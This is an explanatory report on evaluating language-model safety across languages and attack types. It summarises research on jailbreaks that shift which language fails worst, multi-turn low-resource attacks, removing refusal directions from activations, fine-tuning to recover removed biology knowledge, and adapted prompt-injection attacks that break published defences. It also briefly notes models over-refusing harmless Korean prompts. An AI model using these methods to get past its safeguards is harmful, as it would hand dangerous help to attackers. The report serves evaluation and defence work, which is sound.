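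The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreements are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, and two of the three languages have plenty of data. The grader's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one comparison in Japanese, it accepted 40 answers that people found unacceptable and rejected none that they found acceptable. In Kiswahili it erred in both directions. Because the grader's errors differ by language, they can change which language looks hardest.

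Automated grading can also hide a difference between languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the first account of the same exercise, reports that the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages until human reviewers found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

The same worry applies, less severely, to the 1.9 million grades behind the English reversal. When the researchers had three language models grade the same 9,450 responses, the graders disagreed about whether a response was safe in 16.0% of cases in Javanese and 9.5% in English. Errors on that scale could obscure small differences between languages, but they are unlikely to explain Grok's 10-point gap between English and Bengali, especially since the researchers read 300 pairs of answers from the reversed configurations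 and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in low-resource languages.

### Choosing which languages to test

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, suggests dividing languages into three tiers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Full coverage would go to priority languages, chosen for their number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, and variety of script and language family. Further languages would get basic coverage, and low-resource ones a minimum safety floor. The brief recommends a broader selection for tests that imitate attackers, because attackers can use languages that hardly any customers speak.

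The tiers are a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, because most ordinary users write in the priority languages. But good results in the top tier are not evidence that a model meets the floor in the bottom one. That inference would need a ranking of languages by difficulty, which the brief does not provide. The brief cites *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* as evidence that safety can degrade outside English, but that is only half of the study's finding. A developer who relies on the brief might test low-resource languages carefully and treat English as the safe baseline, which would have been a mistake with Grok.

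Two of the brief's other recommendations directly address the problems in the joint test. It says developers should check automated graders separately in each language and report results by language instead of as one score. It also advises testing the bare model separately from the finished product, because a failure in Telugu may come from the model's own refusals or from a filter the developer has placed around it.

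No single language is the hardest case for plain requests across all models. Among the languages in MultiJail, the hardest was Bengali for ChatGPT in 2023, often Swahili or Javanese for the GPT models in the 2026 study, and English for Grok and DeepSeek. A particular model may have a hardest language, but the amount of training text does not identify it, and a ranking from an earlier model or another set of requests may not apply.

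As with an uncertain pilot, it is better to test several candidates and require a pass in each. They should include English, because of the reversals, and the language in which the previous version did worst. The others should be languages with little refusal training that the model still reads well, which an evaluator can find by asking harmless questions first. Clean results support a bound for those languages, provided the grader is reliable in all of them. Extending the bound to another language requires an estimate of the slack, and nobody has measured the slack for the thousands of languages outside the benchmarks. If the model cannot read a language but a later version can, that language needs its own test.

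## How jailbreaks change which language is hardest

An attacker can combine a language with a jailbreak, and the language that is hardest for a model on plain requests may not be hardest once someone disguises the request. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, ran the same harmful requests with and without an attack. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, in ten languages on six models. One attack restates the request in formal logic, and the other surrounds it with instructions meant to prevent a refusal. These are the shares of unsafe answers in six of the languages from Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024:

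| Language | Plain request | Logic attack | Instruction attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.5% | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Spanish | 4.0% | 57.0% | 23.5% |
| Turkish | 28.0% | 59.5% | 92.0% |
| Swahili | 33.0% | 58.0% | 85.5% |
| Bengali | 38.0% | 44.5% | 87.5% |
| Telugu | 49.5% | 27.0% | 81.5% |

The worst language is Telugu for plain requests, English under the logic attack and Turkish under the instruction attack. The logic attack raised the English rate by 53 points and lowered the Telugu rate by more than 22, which put English above Telugu. The instruction attack raised both rates and kept Telugu above English. An evaluator who picked Telugu as the hardest case based on the plain requests, and then ran the logic attack only in Telugu, would have measured a rate of 27%, almost 40 points below the English rate under the same attack. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, English was again above Telugu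 under the logic attack (62.9% and 32.9%), and Telugu was again above English under the instruction attack (86.3% and 54.0%).

The instruction attack reversed the order on three smaller models. Qwen2.5-14B gave unsafe answers to 2% of plain requests in English and 35.5% in Telugu, but under the attack those rates rose to 99.5% in English and 71% in Telugu. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite change. On plain requests, its rates were between 1.5% and 6% in every language, with English tied for the worst. Under the instruction attack, it gave no unsafe answers in English, but 45% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. Atil and colleagues observed that Sonnet 4 usually resisted attempts to trick it in English, and suggest that it was aware of them. An attack may therefore leave English as the safest language if the model has learned to recognise the attack in English, and make it the most dangerous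 if the model has not.

Even the logic attack in Telugu varies in difficulty depending on its wording. When the researchers replaced words in the logical formulas with synonyms, the unsafe rates usually changed a good deal.

### When the model cannot follow the attack

Atil and colleagues suggest that models interpret unusual prompts better in the languages they know best, which makes attacks in those languages more effective. As with GPT-4 in Zulu and Hmong, the rate of harmful answers is a product of two factors:

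harmful rate = chance of not refusing × chance of understanding and answering competently.

The last term is the chance among requests that the model does not refuse. With some invented numbers:

| Language | Chance of not refusing | Chance of a competent answer | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| A language with a moderate amount of data | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| The language with least data | 60% | 25% | 15% |

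The model refuses least often in the language with the least data, but it does the most harm in the middle language, where it gives a competent answer to 24% of harmful requests. An evaluator who tested only the language with the least data would report 15% and miss this higher rate. Between the middle language and the one with the least data, the chance of not refusing doubles from 30% to 60%, while the chance that an answer is competent falls from 80% to 25%. The language with the least data would be the worst only if more than 40% of the model's answers there were competent, since 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40.

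A better model could easily cross that line. If the next version handles the language with the least data as well as the middle one, at 80%, and refuses no more often than before, its harmful rate in that language rises from 15% to 48%. Improving the model would then have made it less safe for that language's speakers.

A jailbreak changes both terms, because it makes refusal less likely but also gives the model more to decode. Suppose an attack raises the chance of not refusing to 90% in all three languages, and lowers the chance of a competent answer to 90% in English, 60% in the middle language and 10% in the last. The harmful rates become 81%, 54% and 9%, so English is now the worst. Once an attack gets past refusals nearly everywhere, the order of languages depends almost entirely on competence. This could explain the logic attack's results on Llama-3.1-70B. The instruction attack may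 have required less skill from the model, in which case its weaker refusals in Telugu would have mattered more than its competence.

An evaluator who counts every reply that is not a refusal as a success will miss the effect of the model's competence in the language. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares three automated graders on an attack that uses low-resource languages. Across three models, keyword matching put the attack's success rate at 92% to 100%, a fine-tuned classifier put it at 50% to 80%, and a grader based on the language model Qwen3 put it at 0% to 6%. If most of the replies were neither refusals nor useful help, that would account for much of the gap. But the graders may also define success differently. Without human labels for the same replies, nobody can tell which grader is most accurate.

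The same reasoning predicts that the effects of a difficult disguise and a difficult language will not simply add up. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) reports that an attack based on prompt structure turned near-total refusal into 80% to 90% compliance on general harms, but weakened when the researchers ran it in a lower-resource language. This is only modest evidence, because the study was a pilot and did not test a truly low-resource language. In this pilot, the prompt that ranked highest on both disguise and scarcity of data was not the hardest for the model to refuse.

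### Attacks tuned to English

Researchers have developed and tested recent attacks almost exclusively in English, according to *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages. An attack that fails in translation may have failed because its author tuned it to English, so its failure doesn't show that the model is safer in the other language.

Lee and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in Korean. Their benchmark, ROK-FORTRESS, has 1,235 jailbreak prompts, translated from English by native speakers, on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Each answer gets a harm score from 0 to 100, weighted by how dangerous the information is. Across 14 models, scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and Mistral Large 3's score was 28 points lower. Replacing American places and institutions in the prompts with Korean ones also lowered scores by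 about 4 points on average.

The researchers considered two explanations for the gap. Red-teamers had refined the prompts by trying them repeatedly on American models, so translation may have spoiled whatever made them effective. Alternatively, Korean itself may make the models more cautious. The researchers tested these explanations by stripping the jailbreak from every prompt, leaving a request of one or two sentences with the same aim. The gap should disappear if translation had weakened the jailbreaks, and remain if Korean makes the models more cautious.

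| Models | Korean compared with English, jailbreak prompts (harm score) | Korean compared with English, plain requests (share answered) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 4.0 points lower | 4.5 points lower |
| Open models | 13.7 points lower | 6.0 points higher |

Across all 14 models, the gap on plain requests averaged only 0.9 points, but closed and open models showed different patterns. The closed models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were more cautious in Korean with or without a jailbreak. Open models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 were less safe in Korean on plain requests but safer in Korean under attack, probably because the jailbreaks became less effective when translated. Because the two columns use different scales, the change of direction for the open models is more informative than the exact sizes of the gaps.

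The models' caution in Korean only partly counts as a pass, because they also refused more of the harmless prompts that the researchers had paired with the harmful ones, in some cases about twice as many as in English. But blanket refusal doesn't fully explain the result. When they did engage with a harmful request, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean than in English. That could be because the attack lost important details in translation or because the models were less capable in Korean.

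Lee and colleagues also discuss two Korean benchmarks with the opposite result, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, in which prompts adapted to Korean culture worked better than direct translations or generic prompts. Both benchmarks use new material written around Korean subjects, and KSAFE-MM adds images, whereas Lee and colleagues kept each prompt's aim and swapped the names. The results may differ because attacks written for Korean are stronger in Korean than attacks converted into it. If so, an evaluator who wants the hardest Korean case would have to develop it in Korean.

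An attack can work differently in two languages even when both have plenty of text data. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tried 363 attack prompts on four models in US English and Mexican Spanish. Native speakers translated the prompts and rated the answers. Role-play attacks were much less effective in Spanish, while attacks that relied on explicit images were more effective. With text alone, attacks also succeeded more often against Pixtral Large than against Qwen Omni in English (55.4% versus 30.5%), but less often in Spanish (33.3% versus 36.4%).

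Those rates include mildly harmful responses, because Ford and colleagues counted any rating above "not at all harmful" as a success. Each language also had different raters. More lenient Spanish raters could have lowered all the Spanish rates, but they could not easily have lowered one and raised another.

Attacks often still work after translation. In *IndicJR* (2026), English attack prompts transferred to every South Asian language in the benchmark, at average rates from about 59% in Nepali and Odia to about 70% in Urdu and Hindi. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that switching languages either protects a model from an English jailbreak or makes the jailbreak worse.

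### Conversations and native speakers

Some attacks approach a forbidden subject gradually over several messages. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, compared such conversations with plain translated requests in English and four African languages. Plain translation rarely worked. Of the seven models tested, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to these requests more than 10% of the time in any language, peaking at 17.4% in isiZulu, and English was the safest language for every model.

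In conversations the order was very different:

| Language | Share of web crawl | Harmful rate, automated translation | Harmful rate, human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Not low-resource | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | 69% | 89% |
| Kiswahili | 0.0095% | 62% | 63% |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | 49% | 62% |
| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | 46% | 58% |

With automated translation, the languages with the least data had the lowest rates. A developer who tested conversations only in isiXhosa would have underestimated the English rate by 27 points. isiXhosa and isiZulu also produced more irrelevant and garbled replies, as one would expect if the translations or the models failed before the models could refuse. The conversations came from a collection that had already worked as jailbreaks in English, which biased the comparison toward a higher English rate, as in the Korean experiment.

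Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. The success rate of the automated attacks correlated strongly with it (0.92 on one measure), and native speakers who corrected the translations raised the rate by about 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. But those speakers also adapted the conversation to the model's replies. Testers in English raised the rate by 15 points with no translation to correct, so much of the improvement in the African languages may have come from adapting the conversation. The automated averages also appear to cover all seven models, while the human testers tried only three.

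The sample was small, with 47 plain requests and 55 conversations, and only one person tested Kiswahili. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are several generations old. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the change in the order of the languages between plain requests and conversations is too large to dismiss.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* seems to contradict them, since it found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder individual requests were in another language. Both findings could be right, because that study used plain requests, few of which were translated badly enough to have an effect. A one-sentence request can also remain clear despite clumsy wording that would derail a conversation in which each message depends on the last. The finding that translation quality hardly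 matters for plain requests may therefore not hold for jailbreaks.

### Whether a shared refusal signal could link languages

If the same internal mechanism produced refusals in every language, a pass in one language would be better evidence about the others. Researchers look for this mechanism in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a refusal direction. Removing this direction from the activations suppresses refusals, and adding it produces them.

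In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues computed this direction from English prompts. Removing it made models far more willing to answer harmful requests in all 14 languages tested. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. Refusals in different languages therefore depend on something shared, and damaging it weakens them all.

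A mechanism shared across languages can still be much weaker in some than in others. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the model separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less cleanly outside English, and they consider this a key reason translated requests get through. Their measure of separation is a rough guide at best, because on Llama it was higher for Yoruba than for German, even though the model refused 96.5% of the harmful requests in German.

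Yoruba was also the exception when the researchers strengthened refusals. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut harmful compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* tests whether Yoruba was a special case by adding three more languages, using the model Qwen2.5-14B:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction |
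|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Belarusian behaves much like English, perhaps because it is close to Russian, which has far more text. In Bashkir and Tajik, the direction computed from English helps, but the model still answers about two in five harmful requests. The link is weaker still in reverse, since removing a direction computed from Bashkir barely affected English refusals, with compliance rising from 5% to 6%. These results come from one model and from machine translations that the researcher could check only through related languages. They suggest that the shared mechanism weakens in the languages with the least data, where evaluators would most like to rely on it.

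A model can also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* examines three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a direction learned from the high-resource languages still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in the low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of them. The level of the scores differed, however. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5 for harmfulness. If harmful requests score 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, while harmless ones score 2 in English and 1 in Swahili, the model can tell them apart in both languages but still answers the harmful requests in Swahili.

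Raising the scores did not stop every harmful request, so an evaluator cannot assume that the language with the largest drop in scores is the hardest. In Qwen2.5-7B, about two thirds of the harmful requests that still got through did so even though the researchers' classifier had labelled them harmful and the method had added the direction. In Gemma 2 9B the figure was 6%, and nearly all of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had mislabelled as harmless.

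The repair improved Llama-3.1-8B only after the researchers added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the language being tested to the classifier's setup. When they used examples from high-resource languages alone, the model became worse at refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones than it had been without the repair. An evaluator who wants to infer refusals in Amharic from a signal measured in English may need to run some tests in Amharic first.

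*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) compares how Sarvam-30B handles harm in English and five Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, or experts. In its middle layers, the direction for harmfulness was nearly the same in English as in the Indian languages, with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 is identical. The experts most associated with harm also overlapped across languages in those layers, at 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the last layer, where the model produces the refusal, that overlap had dropped to 0.03, about what chance would give. Showing that Sarvam-30B recognises harm in Tamil would therefore not show that it refuses harmful requests in Tamil.

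These studies of the mechanism tested plain requests. A jailbreak might lower the harmfulness score, or it might leave the score unchanged and disrupt the later step that produces the refusal. Either effect could vary by language. For plain requests, a shared mechanism is a fair reason to expect that a model that refuses reliably in English will also do so in German or Spanish, but a poor reason to expect the same in Bashkir. It does not establish a maximum failure rate in either case.

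### Testing languages and attacks together

Because the order of languages by difficulty changes with the attack, an evaluator has to rank combinations of language and attack. Testing ten languages with plain requests and with each of two attacks gives 30 combinations. Running 299 trials on each, or 8,970 in total, without a failure would support a 1% bound on the failure rate for each combination, but not for a third attack.

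As with plain requests, the evaluator can ask harmless questions through the attack first, to find which pairs of attack and language the model can follow. For those pairs, native speakers should rework the attack in their own language and adapt it to the model's replies. Resisting a machine-translated English jailbreak supports a claim only about that translation, since an attacker who speaks the language can write a better jailbreak.

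## Whether resistance to a strong attack covers weaker ones

Nobody can try every jailbreak in every language, so a developer may prefer to run the strongest attack it can find and assume that a model that resists it will also resist the rest. Whether that works depends on what "stronger" means. It may mean that one attacker has more access, knowledge or time than another, or that one method has succeeded against more models than others.

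### Stronger attackers and stronger searches

Attackers can be nested. Someone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can leave them alone and type a prompt, and so can do everything that a person with only a chat window can do. Let A be the set of attacks open to the person with the chat window, B the set open to the person with the weights, and best(·) the highest attack success rate in a set. Then

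best(A) ≤ best(B),

because A is part of B. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against deliberately altered inputs, rely on this order. They write that robustness to an attacker with full knowledge of a model implies robustness to one who can only query it, but not the reverse.

A test does not measure best(B), however. The evaluator runs some search, which finds only some of the attacks in B, so

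found(B) ≤ best(B).

These two inequalities don't determine how best(A) compares with found(B). Suppose the best attack that uses the weights succeeds 60% of the time and the best prompt succeeds 40% of the time, but the evaluator, searching for attacks that use the weights, finds none that succeeds more than 5% of the time. The evaluator reports that the model resists attackers with full access and infers that it also resists people who only have a chat window, but then somebody finds the prompt that works 40% of the time.

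Carlini and colleagues list signs that a search for attacks is weak. One is that an attack allowed to change the input more does not succeed more often. Another is that an attack without inside information beats one that has it, in which case the defence has probably hindered the better-informed search without removing the model's errors. They also warn that no attack is strongest against every model, because each relies on assumptions about the model it targets.

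Evaluators can fix part of this by adding the weaker attacks to the stronger search and counting a request as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks 10 of 100 requests and another breaks 8 different ones. The better attack alone succeeds on 10% of requests, but an attacker who tries both gets harmful answers to 18%.

If 1,000 attempts by one attack method all failed on a request, the first 100 failed too, so the hardest-case inference from a longer run to a shorter one needs no further evidence. The inference covers only that method, and if the method relies on chance, it may succeed on a second run.

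### Image classifiers that resist one kind of change

Different kinds of attack are not nested like this, as researchers on image recognition found before chatbots were common. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers to withstand small deliberate changes to pictures. They used CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, and trained one classifier against slight changes to pixel values and another against small rotations and shifts. The table gives the share of pictures that each classifier still labelled correctly under attack:

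| Trained against | Pixel changes | Rotations and shifts | Whichever is worse for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 71.0% | about 9% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | about 83% | 0.0% |

Neither pixel changes nor rotations are the hardest case for both classifiers. Testing the first classifier only on pixel changes would not have revealed its weakness to rotations.

Better training may not remove the conflict. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task in which a classifier must tell +1 from −1 using one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue usually equals the right answer, and each of 10,000 weak clues leans towards it by only 0.02 on average. Each weak clue is nearly useless on its own, but their sum leans towards the right answer by 200, twice its typical random variation.

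A classifier that relies on the strong clue resists an attacker who may shift every clue by 0.04, because that barely affects the strong clue. It fails against an attacker who may make changes totalling 2, which is enough to reverse the strong clue. A classifier that relies on the sum resists the second attacker, who barely affects the sum, but fails against the first, who can move the sum by 400 and reverse it. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can have an average error below 50% against these two kinds of attack, so none does better than giving the same answer every time.

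Results on real photographs are less extreme. A CIFAR10 classifier trained against both pixel changes and rotations labelled 65.7% of pictures correctly when the attacker could choose the worse of the two for each picture. When the attacker could combine a smaller pixel change with a smaller rotation, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mixing lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Passing a separate test for each kind of attack therefore doesn't show that a classifier can resist combinations of them.

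MNIST classifiers trained against three kinds of pixel change appeared to resist attacks that used the model's gradients, which indicate how to change a picture to cause an error. Attacks that did not use gradients had less information about the model, but they found errors the gradient attacks had missed and cut accuracy to 52%.

These experiments are from 2019, but *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that a model's robustness can still vary a good deal with the type of attack and the size of the permitted change. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, therefore uses several different attacks instead of one.

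### Tampering as a substitute for unknown prompts

Evaluators of language models would like one stronger test that covers every prompt, including untried ones. One candidate is model tampering, which changes a model's weights or internal activations instead of only its input. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to safety factors in engineering, because it tests a model under more stress than its users can apply.

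They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and applied eight methods meant to remove its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had released, for 65 models in all. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test. The original model scored 0.70, while guessing scores about 0.25. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five through the input and six through tampering with the model.

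Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how much the attacks raised the models' scores. This suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses, so resistance to one is some evidence of resistance to another. But the figure depends partly on which attacks the researchers chose. The success rates of the five input attacks were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so those five behaved almost like one attack. The tampering attacks were less correlated with them and with each other.

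The result most relevant to the hardest-case inference compares two kinds of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) with the five input attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better kind of fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best input attack did. Che and colleagues then used a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute could see this attack, which fine-tuning matched or beat on 60 of the 65 models.

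The exceptions rose from one model to five when the input attack was unfamiliar, which is the kind of attack a developer most wants to cover. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because all of them come from one original model and most are successive versions from the same eight methods. If each method counts as one independent trial, then even with no exceptions, fine-tuning could still fall short for up to 31% of similar methods, at 95% confidence.

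On the original model, the best input attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack 0.71, so resistance to fine-tuning did not cover prompts, and the slack is at least 4 percentage points. This does not contradict the nesting of attackers, because someone with the weights could also have used the better prompt, but the tampering test did not include it.

Che and colleagues found that the pattern did not extend well to other tasks. Most tampering results on WMDP-Bio were only weakly related to the models' scores on a different biology test from the institute. They also attacked nine variants of the same model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but with so few models they found no clear correlation between the two kinds of attack.

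In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give a clearer case of a model that resists fine-tuning but not a prompt. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Yet when a question came with a passage containing the answer, they used the passage about as readily as an ordinary model would. Models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, resisted the questions with passages but soon gave way to fine-tuning.

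The result with the passage refutes a claim that the model will not help someone work with dangerous biology, but not a claim that the model lacks the knowledge, since the passage supplied it. Combining the two defences improved resistance to several attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning together with a passage. As with the photographs, resistance to each of two kinds of attack did not extend to the combination.

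### When a true bound is too loose to use

Even if tampering always did at least as well as prompting, its result might say little about prompts. These are some of Che and colleagues' WMDP-Bio scores:

| Method for removing knowledge | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
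| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, kept the model close to guessing under every input attack, but tampering brought back most of the lost knowledge. Failing this stronger test gave almost no information about how the model would do against weaker attacks. A developer who knew only the tampering score would have had to allow for prompts reaching a score of up to 0.66, but the best prompt found reached 0.28.

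How much this matters depends on who can tamper with the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so 0.66 is a realistic result. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, users can only write prompts, and rejecting the model because of the 0.66 might mean giving up a useful safeguard. The developer cannot simply rely on the 0.28 either, because it comes from only five attacks and someone may find a better prompt.

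Subtracting a fixed amount from the tampering score would not help, because the gap between the last two columns varies too much. It is 38 points for representation rerouting, 23 for RMU and 7 for TAR, and it is negative for the original model. TAR's small gap is also less useful than it looks, because the method left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

Tampering results may be more useful for predicting a model's worst score under input attacks than for bounding it. Che and colleagues tried to predict this score for each model from its results on four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. An evaluator with a limited budget therefore has some reason to mix kinds of attack, but even with a correlation of 0.83, the prediction for a particular model could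 be far off.

### The strongest attack varies by model

Even within one kind of attack, evaluators have to choose a method. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, most with no more than 8 billion parameters. For each pair of model and attack, they tried many settings and kept the one that made the model's answers most harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1, without lowering its general knowledge score by more than 10%.

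Jailbreak-tuning, a form of fine-tuning, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. An evaluator who used only that attack would have understated the worst case for the other seven. The understatement might often be small, because the three strongest attacks had similar average scores (0.84, 0.82 and 0.81). But attacks with similar averages can still differ widely on one model, and the evaluator cannot identify those models without running the other attacks. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack, so in this study the choice of attack affected how badly a model failed more than whether it failed.

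The limit on lost knowledge also affects which attack counts as strongest. Without that limit, the harshest fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B cut the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded may refuse no harmful requests but be unable to give useful answers to any of them. The attack that removes the most refusals is therefore not always the most harmful. The same is true of jailbreaks in languages that a model processes poorly.

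Hossain and colleagues also show that resistance to a weak attack is poor evidence of resistance to a strong one. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened form of fine-tuning, and on Qwen3-8B the harmfulness score under that weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version, every defended model in this experiment scored 0.82 or more.

Closed models show similar differences under jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models using automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

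| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search that learns from refusals | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Repeated search succeeded most often against all three models, so its success rate was an upper bound for the other attacks in the table. The bound was almost tight for Fable 5.1, but on Fable 5 it was about 12 times the success rate of persuasion. Part of that difference may come from the test itself, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1.

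The ranking of attacks can also change within one subject. Another method, which refines a single prompt step by step, succeeded slightly less often than the search against Opus 4.8 overall (7.66% compared with 8.52%) but much more often on cybersecurity requests (18.5% compared with 11.4%). The comparison is not exact because this method made fewer attempts in total. Still, a developer who is mainly worried about cyberattacks should not choose a test by its overall success rate.

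### Why adapted attacks overturn earlier results

Many published defences passed a test against a fixed set of attacks and failed once somebody adapted an attack to them. Much of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of the user. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, reports such a reversal for an existing filter called PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 defences included several more:

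| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | *AttriGuard* |

Fixed sets of attacks mislead partly because developers build defences with the published attacks in mind, and often train on them. A low success rate may then show only that the defence recognises those examples. The attacks also go out of date. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have looked excellent on the fixed test.

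The choice of test cases may exaggerate some of the reported increases in attack success. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adapted attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that did best against fixed attacks. But it tested fixed attacks on 420 cases and, to save money, tested adapted attacks on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. This difference does not account for the larger increases that Nasr and colleagues found.

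An adapted attack may not be the worst case either. In a few cases, mostly where a defence was already weak, *AutoDojo*'s adapted attacks succeeded less often than the fixed one. A real attacker could have used the fixed attack there, so the evaluator should count a success by either attack. Different searches for attacks can also produce different success rates against the same defence. Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard 71% of the time, compared with 52.5% in *AttriGuard*. The tests differed in more than the search, but a developer who treated 52.5% as the maximum would have underestimated the success rate in the other test.

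Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works, as nesting predicts. Against a defence called MELON, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no such knowledge and 95% with full knowledge. Because this knowledge helps, security researchers assume that attackers will learn a defence's design, even if the developer tries to keep it secret.

Not every defence fails against adapted attacks. *AttriGuard* reports that such attacks got past its own defence only 6.56% of the time on a Gemini model and 9.84% on a Llama model, and that giving the attacker a larger budget did not help. These rates are 4 and 6 successes in 61 cases, so even on similar cases the true rate for the Gemini model could be as high as about 14%. All the successes followed the same pattern, which suggests that a search aimed at that pattern might find more. The result is still better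 evidence than a pass on fixed attacks, because the search could adapt to the defence.

### What a red team has shown when it finds nothing

When a search for attacks finds nothing, the system may be robust or the search may not have worked. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence against prompt injection, reports such a case. Its researchers ran a published program that learns to improve its attacks from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The researchers wrote that a failed run is not evidence of strong resistance to adapted attacks, and they claimed robustness only to fixed attacks.

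An evaluator can test a search method on systems with known weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking defences that others have already broken and building models that are broken on purpose. If a red team finds the flaw in 18 of 20 such models, its failure to find one in the real model is some evidence that the model has none, but that failure is very little evidence if the team finds only 2 of 20. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so 18 of 20 probably overstates how often the team would find a natural flaw.

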